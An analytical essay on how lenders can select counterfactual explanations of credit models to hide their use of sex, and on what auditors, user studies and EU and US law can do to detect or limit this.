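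This helps the patient if the costs reflect his preferences. If a lender sets the costs, giving sex the same infinite cost keeps it out of every refusal letter. Fernández-Loría and colleagues want system developers and domain experts to adapt explanations to their context. That is reasonable in a hospital or a company's own data science team, but in an adversarial setting it leaves the choice of explanation with the provider.

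Providers also have a reason not to offer a full list. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough explanations could reveal the model. In the loan example, three are enough. If the lender tells the applicant that she could have crossed the boundary with 12 thousand more income, with three more years of employment or as a man, and she knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can work out that a year is worth 4 thousand of income and being male is worth 12 thousand. The complete rule is then

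income in thousands + 4 · years employed + 12 (if male) ≥ 60

Someone would need many more explanations to reconstruct a complicated model, but a firm worried about competitors, or about applicants who game the system, may still refuse to give more than one or two. The 12 in this formula, though, is the most valuable thing the applicant could learn.

### Recommendations that do no harm

Another reply is that a single explanation can be good enough if it never leaves people worse off. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, which appeared at AISTATS in May 2026. They assume that each person weighs the benefit of a better prediction against the burden of changing their data, and they call a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing would have.

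Explanations that approximate the model can fail this test. Suppose a lender explains its model f through a simpler model h, and people act on h as if it were accurate. For scores where higher is better, h can be safe for everyone, whatever their costs, only if

h(x′) − h(x) ≤ f(x′) − f(x)  for every x′ that f scores above x

The simple model must never overestimate an improvement, or someone could make a change that turns out not to be worth it. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee that this condition holds.

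Vo and colleagues contrast such approximations with recommended actions that come with their true predicted outcomes, a category that includes counterfactual explanations. The recipient then knows what she would gain and what the action would require of her. She can't end up worse off if she either follows the recommendation or does nothing. They also prove that a recommendation could have led to any non-harmful response that another explanation produces. This holds for whole methods of explanation only if people with the same data respond in the same way to the same explanation. A provider could make that more likely by asking about their preferences first.

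In a simulation of 100 people described by one feature, LIME led 95% to make themselves worse off. Another approximation, based on the model's local slope and curvature, led 49% to do so. Recommendations harmed nobody, even though the researchers generated them at random.

That last detail shows how little the guarantee requires of the recommendations. The random recommendations did no harm because the simulated people ignored the bad ones. Real people would also have to know how hard each change would be for them, reach the recommended profile exactly and apply again before the model changes. The previous sections gave reasons to doubt that they could do the last two.

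Advice also counts as "non-harmful" by comparison with doing nothing, not with better advice. Suppose the loan is worth 20 units of effort to the applicant, and each extra thousand of income takes her half a unit. Raising her income by 12 thousand would leave her 14 units better off, and raising it by 30 thousand only 5. She would accept either recommendation, so the lender from the earlier example could send her the worse one without violating the condition.

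Vo and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage for the decision maker, who can choose the recommendations that best serve its own goals. They trained a model and its recommendations together on the German credit data to make the predictions as accurate as possible after people had responded to the recommendations. This gave an F₁ score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for ordinary counterfactuals. The lender gained from this, but only 84% of the simulated applicants found the new recommendations worth following, while all of them had followed the ordinary ones.

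### What people do with counterfactuals

Most of the arguments so far make assumptions about how people read an explanation, but few designers of counterfactual methods have tested them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

In their own experiment, 127 participants recruited online tried to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features, including units drunk, weight and gender. In a first round of 40 cases, participants saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another also saw a causal explanation, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group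 saw only the correct answer. Everyone then made predictions for 40 new cases without feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust at the end.

| Group | Correct predictions, both rounds | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted slightly but significantly better than the control group, and not significantly better than the causal group. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because half the cases were over the limit. The counterfactual group also reported more trust and satisfaction than the causal group, but its differences from the control group were too small to rule out chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust a system more when it gives a counterfactual than when it gives a decision without an explanation.

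Participants also made better predictions about gender and whether someone had eaten than about weight, units or drinking time, and they improved between the rounds only on the first two. This happened whichever explanation they had seen. If the same is true in lending, people may find it harder to learn how a model uses income than how it uses sex, and sex is the feature a lender is more likely to leave out.

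Warren and colleagues summarise earlier studies of perceived fairness. In one, people judged explanations of how the input would have to change as fairer than explanations based on similar cases. In another, explanations of the first kind raised people's ratings of a system's fairness and helped them spot fairness problems in individual cases. Warren and colleagues also describe a study in which people who saw contrasting rules felt that they understood a system better, but predicted its output no better than people without explanations and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

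*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals help people plan. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been rejected for an internship. They could choose up to four courses over three semesters to improve a student's skills, and they earned a bonus if the plan led to acceptance, with a larger bonus for a faster plan. The employer's explanation was either a counterfactual with exact skill levels or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. In some cases the courses suggested by the explanation fitted into two semesters, while in others they took three even though a two-semester plan would have succeeded. The model that produced the explanations had no access to the timetable, just as a lender doesn't know about an applicant's childcare.

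The first experiment had 100 participants after exclusions, and the third, which showed two counterfactuals side by side, had 102.

| Experiment and explanation | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, suggestion fits | Semesters, suggestion doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| First: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Third: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
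| Third: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Giving students one counterfactual led to acceptance no more often than giving them a simple list of skills. When the counterfactual's suggestion didn't fit the timetable, the students had to wait longer. Two counterfactuals did raise the success rate, which supports offering several. But when neither fitted, participants still mostly followed one of them and missed the faster plan. About three quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals in both experiments, usually because they were more specific. A second experiment, with 100 people, replaced the counterfactuals with bar charts of each skill's importance and found no improvement over reason codes.

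The task was artificial, and the researchers designed the awkward timetables so that only one of seven successful combinations of courses took two semesters. We can therefore infer little about real life from the size of the delay. It is more informative that most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when it was a poor fit and they had been told that speed mattered. If loan applicants do the same, they will work on whichever feature the lender puts in its letter, so choosing that feature gives the lender considerable power.

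People may also disagree with a provider about which advice is easiest to follow. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 online workers and a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. The researchers thought the results supported estimating how much effort each change takes for each person, instead of using one distance measure for everyone.

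Neither Warren and colleagues nor Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation leaves out a sensitive feature, which is a different skill from spotting a fairness problem that the explanation shows. An experiment could show refusals to three groups of people and ask each group whether the model treats women differently. The first two groups would see refusals from a model like the lender's, with explanations that name sex for the first group and income for the second. The third group would see the income explanations, but from a model that ignores sex. If the second and third groups gave the same answers, the omission would have hidden the model's use of sex.

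## Can an auditor tell that an explanation was selected to hide something?

An applicant who sees only her own refusal letter is unlikely to notice that it leaves out sex. An auditor can ask for more, such as the lender's code, other people's letters or permission to query the model. But before accusing the lender of improperly selecting an explanation, the auditor needs a definition of improper selection. Hinns and colleagues published one in January 2026 and examined how often an auditor could apply it.

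### A definition of cherry-picking

The definition starts from the explanation specification, which is the full procedure for producing an explanation: the models, the data, the methods with their settings, and the rule for ranking the results. Running every method in the specification on every model in it gives the candidates for an applicant x:

candidates(x) = all explanations A(f, x), for each model f and each method A in the specification

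If a method uses random numbers, each seed counts as a separate method, so every run has one definite result. A utility function u(x, e) scores each candidate e, and a tie-breaking rule orders candidates with equal scores. This produces a strict ranking, and an explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

In the loan example, the utility is the negative distance, so closer candidates score higher. With distance measured in units of 10 thousand and 2 years, the ranking depends on whether the specification holds sex fixed.

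| Candidate | Distance | Rank if every feature may change | Rank if sex is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male instead of female | 1.0 | 1 | Not a candidate |
| Raise of 12 thousand | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 more years employed | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

A lender that reports the raise is cherry-picking if its specification lets every feature change, but not if the specification openly holds sex fixed. The applicant gets the same letter either way and learns just as little about how the model treats women. If the restriction is stated, though, an auditor can at least object to it.

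The definition therefore covers departures from the provider's own procedure, whatever the motive. A lender that reports the second-closest candidate because it is easier to understand has also cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results. They don't settle what makes a specification fair, so a lender that faithfully follows a bad one hasn't cherry-picked under this definition.

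### Choosing the rule after seeing the candidates

Suppose the lender computes all three candidates before deciding how to rank them. It can then put either the raise or the three extra years first by changing the units, as we saw earlier. An auditor who reruns the stated procedure will always find that the reported explanation ranks first, because the lender chose the ranking rule to put it there.

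Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of her five candidate explanations are enough to show the problem.

| Candidate | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A provider would choose the first candidate if its rule were to change as few features as possible, and the second if its rule were to minimize straight-line distance, with each numerical feature scaled from 0 to 1. A provider that used the first rule but wants to avoid mentioning gender can report the second candidate and disclose only the second rule. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*. Both rules are common in research, so an auditor would struggle to show that the disclosed one is a pretext.

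This freedom has limits. Two other candidates for the same woman both have an income of €30,000, a permanent job and an age of 35, but the second is also male. The second makes every change the first makes plus one more, so no rule that penalises changes could rank it above the first.

### Checking a fully disclosed procedure

Under what Hinns and colleagues call full procedural access, the provider states its models, methods and ranking rule, and shares its code and seeds. The auditor can then rerun everything in the stated specification, but this may differ from the one the provider used.

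The researchers tested this on the US census data with a random forest and DiCE's random search. Ten seeds gave ten candidates for each person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. (The printed formula for one hidden rule gives such explanations a score of 100,000, which would favour them, but the text makes clear that the provider wanted to exclude them, so the sign is probably a slip.)

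When the provider claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor caught the false claim within the first ten cases, because some reported explanations were not the closest. Two candidates are rarely equally close, so a substitute for the closest one is usually visibly farther away.

When the provider instead claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Many candidates tie because the number of changed features is a small whole number, so the provider can often choose one that leaves sex unchanged without a worse score. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, the probability that a random sample of ten contains none is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

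The auditor compared only the number of changes, so this test was more lenient than the definition, which also requires a fixed tie-breaking rule. If the provider had committed to reporting the tied candidate with the lowest seed number, the auditor could have checked that too, and might have caught the provider sooner.

### Missing seeds and private models

An auditor with partial access lacks some part of the specification. The provider might keep its model private, so that the auditor has to estimate the model from its predictions, or it might share its code without the random seeds.

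Hinns and colleagues examined how much a missing seed matters by comparing an unrestricted search with one that locked the sensitive features. They repeated each of the 100 runs described earlier, which had different model and search seeds, with those features locked. In 25 of the resulting 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

Locking some features can improve the results of DiCE's random search, although a perfect search could never do better under tighter constraints. The random search tries changing one feature, then two, and so on, and stops at the first combination that works. A lock can keep it from trying useless changes. An auditor who expects a hidden lock to make explanations longer would therefore often be wrong. Proximity and plausibility also varied enough between seeds to obscure the lock's effect.

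The lock did have a detectable effect. In the other pairs, the restricted search either did worse than the unrestricted one or tied with it, whereas we would expect it to do better in about half the pairs if locking made no difference. But an auditor who gets a single set of explanations, without the seeds, has no matching unrestricted run to compare it with.

Missing seeds also make the definition hard to apply. If the specification allows any seed, another run might always produce a candidate that nobody has seen. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of candidates is finite in practice, but it can be enormous. Hinns and colleagues point out that a single better candidate is enough to establish cherry-picking, while ruling it out can require checking every candidate. But by that standard, an honest lender that ran its search once would usually count as cherry-picking,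 because some other seed would have found a closer counterfactual. A better candidate is evidence against the lender only if we know which seeds it was supposed to use.

### Only the letters

Sometimes the auditor has only the explanations, for example when refused applicants pool their letters or give them to a journalist. Hinns and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot then detect cherry-picking if nothing restricts the models, the methods or the ranking rule.

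For any explanation we can write down, some model and method together produce it, so without restrictions the candidates include every possible explanation. To clear the lender, the auditor would have to show that no candidate ranks above the reported one, and no general procedure can do that. Accusing the lender is no easier, because we can always invent a specification that ranks the reported explanation first.

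The proposition is easy to prove because it assumes that the auditor knows almost nothing. In practice, an auditor may know what type of model the lender uses, and the researchers make an exception for this case. They measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. If a set of explanations implies a pattern too complicated for the stated class, something in the provider's account is false.

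Suppose our lender says it uses a weighted sum. It writes to a woman earning 40 thousand that it would have approved her as a man, and to a man earning 60 thousand that it would have approved him as a woman. In a weighted sum, being male always adds the same number of points. That number must be positive if the woman's letter is true and negative if the man's is true, so the letters can't both be true of such a model.

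This exception lets an auditor detect contradictions, but explanations can be selective without contradicting each other. The lender's three possible explanations for the refused applicant all fit the same weighted sum, so any selection from them does too.

An auditor who pools letters can still find discrimination without finding cherry-picking. The man from the earlier comparison was told he would have got the loan with an income of 40 thousand and 2 years employed, which is the refused woman's record. If the same model made both decisions and the man's letter is true, the lender would have approved a man with her record, even though neither letter mentions sex.

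Such matches are rare when a model uses many features. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an auditor needs when each explanation describes a whole region of similar people, as those from Anchors and LIME do. If the lender says that it refuses almost everyone over 35 with a low income, the auditor can look at the decisions for other people who fit that description, provided the pool contains enough of them. The number of cases required is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population covered by the narrowest explanation.

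That number can be impossibly large. In an artificial example with d features, the researchers prove that a locally linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that the model's explanations are trustworthy. The result doesn't directly apply to counterfactuals, which describe a single changed record instead of a region. But to verify a counterfactual from pooled decisions alone, the auditor would have to find somebody with that exact record.

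### What can an explanation establish about a model?

Even a true explanation may reveal very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models the recipient considers possible. The decision rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat a random sample of other cases.

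Counterfactual explanations are provably uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, meaning one whose output has a well-defined slope everywhere. For example, if a counterfactual is valid but not necessarily the nearest, an approval at 52 thousand is compatible with a refusal at 53 thousand and another approval at 54 thousand, because a smooth score can rise and fall any number of times. A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest would add information, because it would imply that the model refuses every closer profile. But an auditor who suspects selection can't take that guarantee on trust.

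Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. In the loan example, the applicant could work out the complete rule from three explanations because she knew the model was a weighted sum. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more letters doesn't make up for knowing nothing about the model.

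The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that, without causal assumptions, explanations computed after a decision cannot certify that the decision process was fair. That is a good reason not to accept a reassuring letter as proof of fairness. An auditor can still use explanations to find evidence of unfairness, since a single true explanation that names only sex shows that the model uses sex.

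The prospects for detection are better when explanations are false. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, studied an attack on LIME and SHAP. These methods query the model about artificial records, so a dishonest provider can build a model that discriminates against real people but not on such records. The explanations then attribute the model's decisions to a harmless feature.

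The AXE test uses the feature that an explanation ranks highest to predict the model's decision for a person from its decisions for people with similar values of that feature. In one experiment on the German credit data, predictions from the protected feature were all correct, while those from the harmless one were correct 68% of the time. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten experiments. Two older measures, which change a feature and observe the effect on the output, failed in half of their tests.

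The manipulated models used only the protected feature to make decisions about real people, so AXE had an unusually clear signal to detect. AXE also evaluates importance scores, not counterfactuals. Cherry-picking would be harder to expose with this kind of test, because the lender's statement about income is true and income helps predict its decisions.

### How far do the cherry-picking experiments reach?

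Hinns and colleagues ran their experiments on one data set and one type of model, and nearly all of them used DiCE's random search. A provider can easily hide something with that method, because its results vary a great deal between seeds and it doesn't look for the best counterfactual. An exact method would remove the noise from seeds, but the provider could still choose the units afterwards, so omittance is a problem well beyond DiCE.

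The choice of signal matters more. In the seed experiments, the researchers looked for cherry-picking in average sparsity, proximity and plausibility. But a provider that keeps sex out of its explanations changes which features they name, and may not make them any worse. The researchers note that restricting the search can even improve the scores when computing time is limited.

A more direct test would be to count how often the explanations change a feature such as sex. With access to the candidates, the auditor could compare the count for the best ones with the count for the reported ones. Suppose that in each of 20 cases, half of the candidates tied for first place change sex. A provider that broke ties at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of never reporting one of them. The provider might reply that it had held sex fixed all along, but then it would have to admit that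 its stated specification was wrong.

The experiments show that quality scores are poor evidence of cherry-picking, but they don't show that every statistical test would fail. Counting how often explanations mention a feature is much less useful when the auditor can't see the candidates they were chosen from. If none of a lender's letters mentions sex, the lender may have barred the method from changing it, chosen explanations that leave it out, or built a model that ignores it.

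### Testing the model directly

An auditor who can query the model can run the direct test suggested earlier, which changes only the refused woman's sex. The test shows that the model would have approved a man with her record, so the auditor doesn't need to work out how the lender chose its explanation.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, analyse this kind of test. They call two records that differ only in the feature under investigation a pair, and say that the pair is responsive if the model treats the two differently. One responsive pair proves that the model uses the feature. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, then

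probability that n random pairs miss all of them = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If 1% of pairs are responsive, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. In the loan example, only pairs near the threshold are responsive, because being male adds just 0.6 points. The auditor can save queries by starting with women whom the lender narrowly refused. A negative result applies only to the feature tested, so it doesn't rule out discrimination through a proxy such as career breaks.

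Yadav and colleagues also ask whether explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If the model is a weighted sum, a single truthful counterfactual is enough. As we saw, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance changes every feature with a nonzero weight, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature in question has changed.

We can try this on the loan model by treating sex as a number that runs from 0 for female to 1 for male. With the usual units, the closest counterfactual for the refused woman is a raise of 3.9 thousand, 0.6 more years employed and a value of 0.47 for sex. This is absurd as advice, but it proves that the model uses all three features.

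The result depends on choices that a provider normally controls. If the lender locks sex, the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. The same can happen if the lender measures distance by adding up absolute changes, because the counterfactual may then change only income. An auditor who wants to use this shortcut has to specify the method the lender uses.

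Other kinds of explanation can also help an auditor. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider reveals the sequence of tests that led to each decision. In one tree trained on the census data, their auditor needed 11 queries on average to establish that the model used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. In a larger tree trained on credit data, it needed 54 instead of 905.

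These savings shrink if the provider may be lying about its explanations. Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes one query. To check that it is the closest, the auditor can sample records closer to the applicant and see whether the model approves any of them. With an income unit of 10 thousand, this check could expose the lender, because the male record at distance 1.0 is closer than the raise at 1.2. With a unit of 15 thousand, the raise is at 0.8, so the auditor would not sample the male record, which is farther away. For some types of model, a complete check is also computationally hard.

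Yadav and colleagues find that verifying an Anchors explanation can take more queries than auditing without one. Detecting an error of size Δ in the explanation's stated accuracy takes a number of queries proportional to 1/Δ², while testing pairs directly takes a number proportional to 1/Δ when a share Δ of the pairs is responsive. If Δ is 1%, that is 10,000 queries versus 100, ignoring constant factors. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing pairs without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

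### When the provider recognises the test

Direct testing assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary applicants. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if all the answers come from a different model, the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone.

A provider may not even need a second model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study audits that compare the approval rates of two groups. If the audit tolerates a gap of ε, a provider with a larger gap has to falsify at least

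(true gap − ε) · size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. In an audit with 200 people in each group, a provider that exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point can pass by changing two of its 400 answers.

The auditor can include some cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from the provider's public service. But if it knows 20 of the 400 answers, and the provider falsifies two without recognising which cases are known, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching a false answer.

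Godinot and colleagues propose having the provider label a much larger set of cases, from which the auditor retrieves a subset using an encryption technique that hides its selection from the provider. To hide the same gap reliably, the provider then has to falsify many more labels, which makes the auditor more likely to catch a false one.

As a precedent for their concern, they cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam advertisements than ordinary users did.

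A pair of records that differ only in sex would be particularly easy to recognise, and a lender could hide its use of sex by giving both the same answer. The auditor can make the test less conspicuous by using decisions the lender has already made. The refused woman's letter already records the decision on her application, so the auditor only needs to submit the male version, mixed in with ordinary applications.

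Access to the model's internal workings could also help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. More queries and a larger auditing network improved estimates of the gap between two groups' average predictions more than deeper access to the model did. But access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. These results suggest that an auditor may need only modest access to measure unfairness when the developer's answers are honest, but much deeper access to establish that the answers are honest. The experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may differ for a real lender.

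### Selecting the model instead

Inspecting the model doesn't reveal how the provider chose it. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the decision it wants for a particular person. For each of four data sets, they trained more than 2,000 models with different settings, methods and seeds. They counted the people for whom at least one model reversed the decision of a reference model while scoring at most 1% worse on a standard measure of prediction error. They repeated the count with further checks on accuracy, calibration and differences between groups.

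| Data | Decisions that could be reversed | With the further checks |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US census | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The German figures come from only 200 people, but the problem appears in all four data sets. An auditor who receives the training data and code can retrain the selected model and get the same result, because the provider hasn't tampered with the model. According to Chou and colleagues, the auditor can detect the selection only if the provider registered its search plan in advance.

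A lender can also choose a model afterwards, as it can a ranking rule, and this can defeat even the direct test of changing the applicant's sex. After receiving a complaint, the lender could search for an equally accurate model that refuses both the applicant and a man with the same record. If it told the auditor that this model had made the original decision, changing her sex would not change the result, and every answer the auditor received would be true of the replacement model.

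## What do laws and proposed safeguards do about the provider's choice?

The lender can change its model or its explanations after a complaint unless something committed it to them beforehand. EU and US law require lenders to explain many refusals, but the main legal duties don't specify which algorithm, settings or ranking rule to use. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this choice, though only some would have revealed the role of sex to the refused applicant.

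### The GDPR and changed data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. They can usually contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must contain. An Austrian phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

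An expert for the Austrian court thought the company should disclose much more, including the data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. In the loan example, the formula alone would have shown the applicant that men get 0.6 extra points.

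The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people could not easily understand either. The court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have changed the result.

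That comes close to approving counterfactual explanations, but it leaves the decision to the national court. It also doesn't specify the algorithm, the settings or the ranking rule. A raise of 12 thousand is a variation that would have led to a different result, so the lender could argue that its usual letter is enough.

Other parts of the judgment favour the applicant. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the lender used, and its main purpose is to help her give her view and contest the decision. If the lender's letter mentions only her income, she won't learn from it that the model also used her years employed and her sex. If a court made the lender disclose which data it used, she would learn that her sex counted, though perhaps not how much.

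### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly affects people in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask it for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

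This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, 2026), concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does. If so, Article 86 matters mainly when a person makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions.

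It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses in the same list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it already formally applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

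The amendment may give lenders an even longer exemption. High-risk systems in service before the new date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Read literally, this would let a private lender avoid Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old model's design.

Article 86 doesn't specify the algorithm, the settings or the ranking rule either, so a lender could describe income as the main element of its decision. BEUC wants official guidelines that require explanations to let people recognise violations of their rights, including discrimination. A letter that left out sex would then be inadequate, but the applicant would still need some way to discover the omission.

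### Principal reasons in the US

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are denied credit to the specific principal reasons for the denial. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't allow lenders to omit a principal reason, but lenders can name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and they can choose among several methods of selecting reasons.

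The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the threshold.

In the loan example, suppose the average applicant earns 50 thousand and has worked 4 years, and half of applicants are men. Applicants who narrowly passed earn 42 thousand and have worked 2 years on average, and 90% of them are men. These are the refused woman's shortfalls in points.

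| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Years employed | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.30 | 0.54 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the comparison with all applicants produces income and years employed, while the other comparison produces sex and income. US law therefore restricts the ranking rule more than EU law does, but the lender's choice of comparison can still determine whether sex appears. The same Act prohibits sex discrimination in lending, so a lender that named sex would be admitting to a violation.

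In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex model. The guidance didn't prescribe an algorithm for finding those reasons. Regulators can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### Several explanations, or a merged one

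If the lender had to report all three single changes, the applicant would learn that being a man would have been enough. But if a rule only required three explanations, the lender could comply without mentioning sex by locking that feature and reporting a raise, more years employed, and a combination of the two.

A stricter rule could require one explanation for every feature that can reverse the decision by itself. This would reveal the role of sex to the refused applicant, but not to the woman with an income of 30 thousand, because changing her sex alone would not reverse the decision. The letter could also become very long if the model has many features. Bordt and colleagues found 100 or more counterfactuals for each person, which would certainly be too many to include, and the CJEU's demand for concise explanations counts against long lists.

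In an experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, people made more successful plans with two counterfactuals than with reason codes, which is some evidence that a short list helps people plan. But each additional explanation reveals more of the model, and three were enough to reconstruct the lender's whole formula.

Merging the explanations would keep the letter short, but the result depends on how the lender merges them.

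| Method of merging | Merged change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Make every change | 12 thousand more income, 3 more years employed, male | 4.2 |
| Average the changes | 4 thousand more income, 1 more year employed, one-third male | 3.0 |
| Keep features named by most explanations | None | 2.4 |

An explanation that combines all three changes does include sex, but it implies that the applicant needed all of them when any one would have been enough. She cannot act on the average, and if the lender rounds "one-third male" to female, her score is only 2.8. A majority vote leaves nothing to report, because each explanation names a different feature. Listing the three features and noting that changing any one would have been enough is more useful than any of these methods, but it does not merge the explanations.

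### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues argue that limiting the provider's hidden choices is better than looking for signs of selection afterwards. They want providers to disclose the complete explanation specification, including every setting, every random seed and the amount of computing used. They recommend measuring computing in steps or model evaluations, because a time limit lets a faster computer search further.

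As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues propose requiring providers to disclose their method and its settings. They expect this to reduce manipulation, because providers could no longer keep changing their method unnoticed, but not to end it. Brughmans and colleagues also call for more transparency about how providers produce explanations.

Disclosure limits the lender most if it happens before the lender sees any results. The lender could deposit its specification with a regulator, or publish a hash of the specification file, a short code that would no longer match if the lender changed the file. If the file includes the model, this also prevents the lender from answering a complaint with a replacement model.

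Registration prevents a lender from selecting a specification after the fact, but the lender can still choose a bad one in advance. Suppose it has registered an income unit of 10 thousand and no locks. It then has to tell the applicant that a man would have got the loan, because it can no longer change the unit to 15 thousand. But it could have registered 15 thousand from the start, or locked sex, or tested many specifications on last year's applicants and registered the one that named sex least often. Publishing the specification helps with bad choices made in advance, though a reader is more likely to question a lock on sex than an income unit of 15 thousand.

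Random seeds need their own rule. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring a set of seeds beforehand or combining the results from several. In the simplified random search described earlier, about 23% of runs would name sex, so with ten declared seeds the chance that no run names it is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. If the lender reports all ten results, the applicant will therefore probably see sex named. If it reports only the most frequent feature, she will usually see income or years employed instead.

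### A common standard and exact search

An industry standard would take many of these choices away from the lender. Hinns and colleagues want fields such as banking to agree on ranking rules, permitted changes, types of model, explanation methods and reporting. They argue that each field needs its own standard because risks and legal aims differ. Goethals and colleagues want governments to lead the standard-setting and to give the people affected a say. They expect different methods to suit different situations, and think a global consensus will take time.

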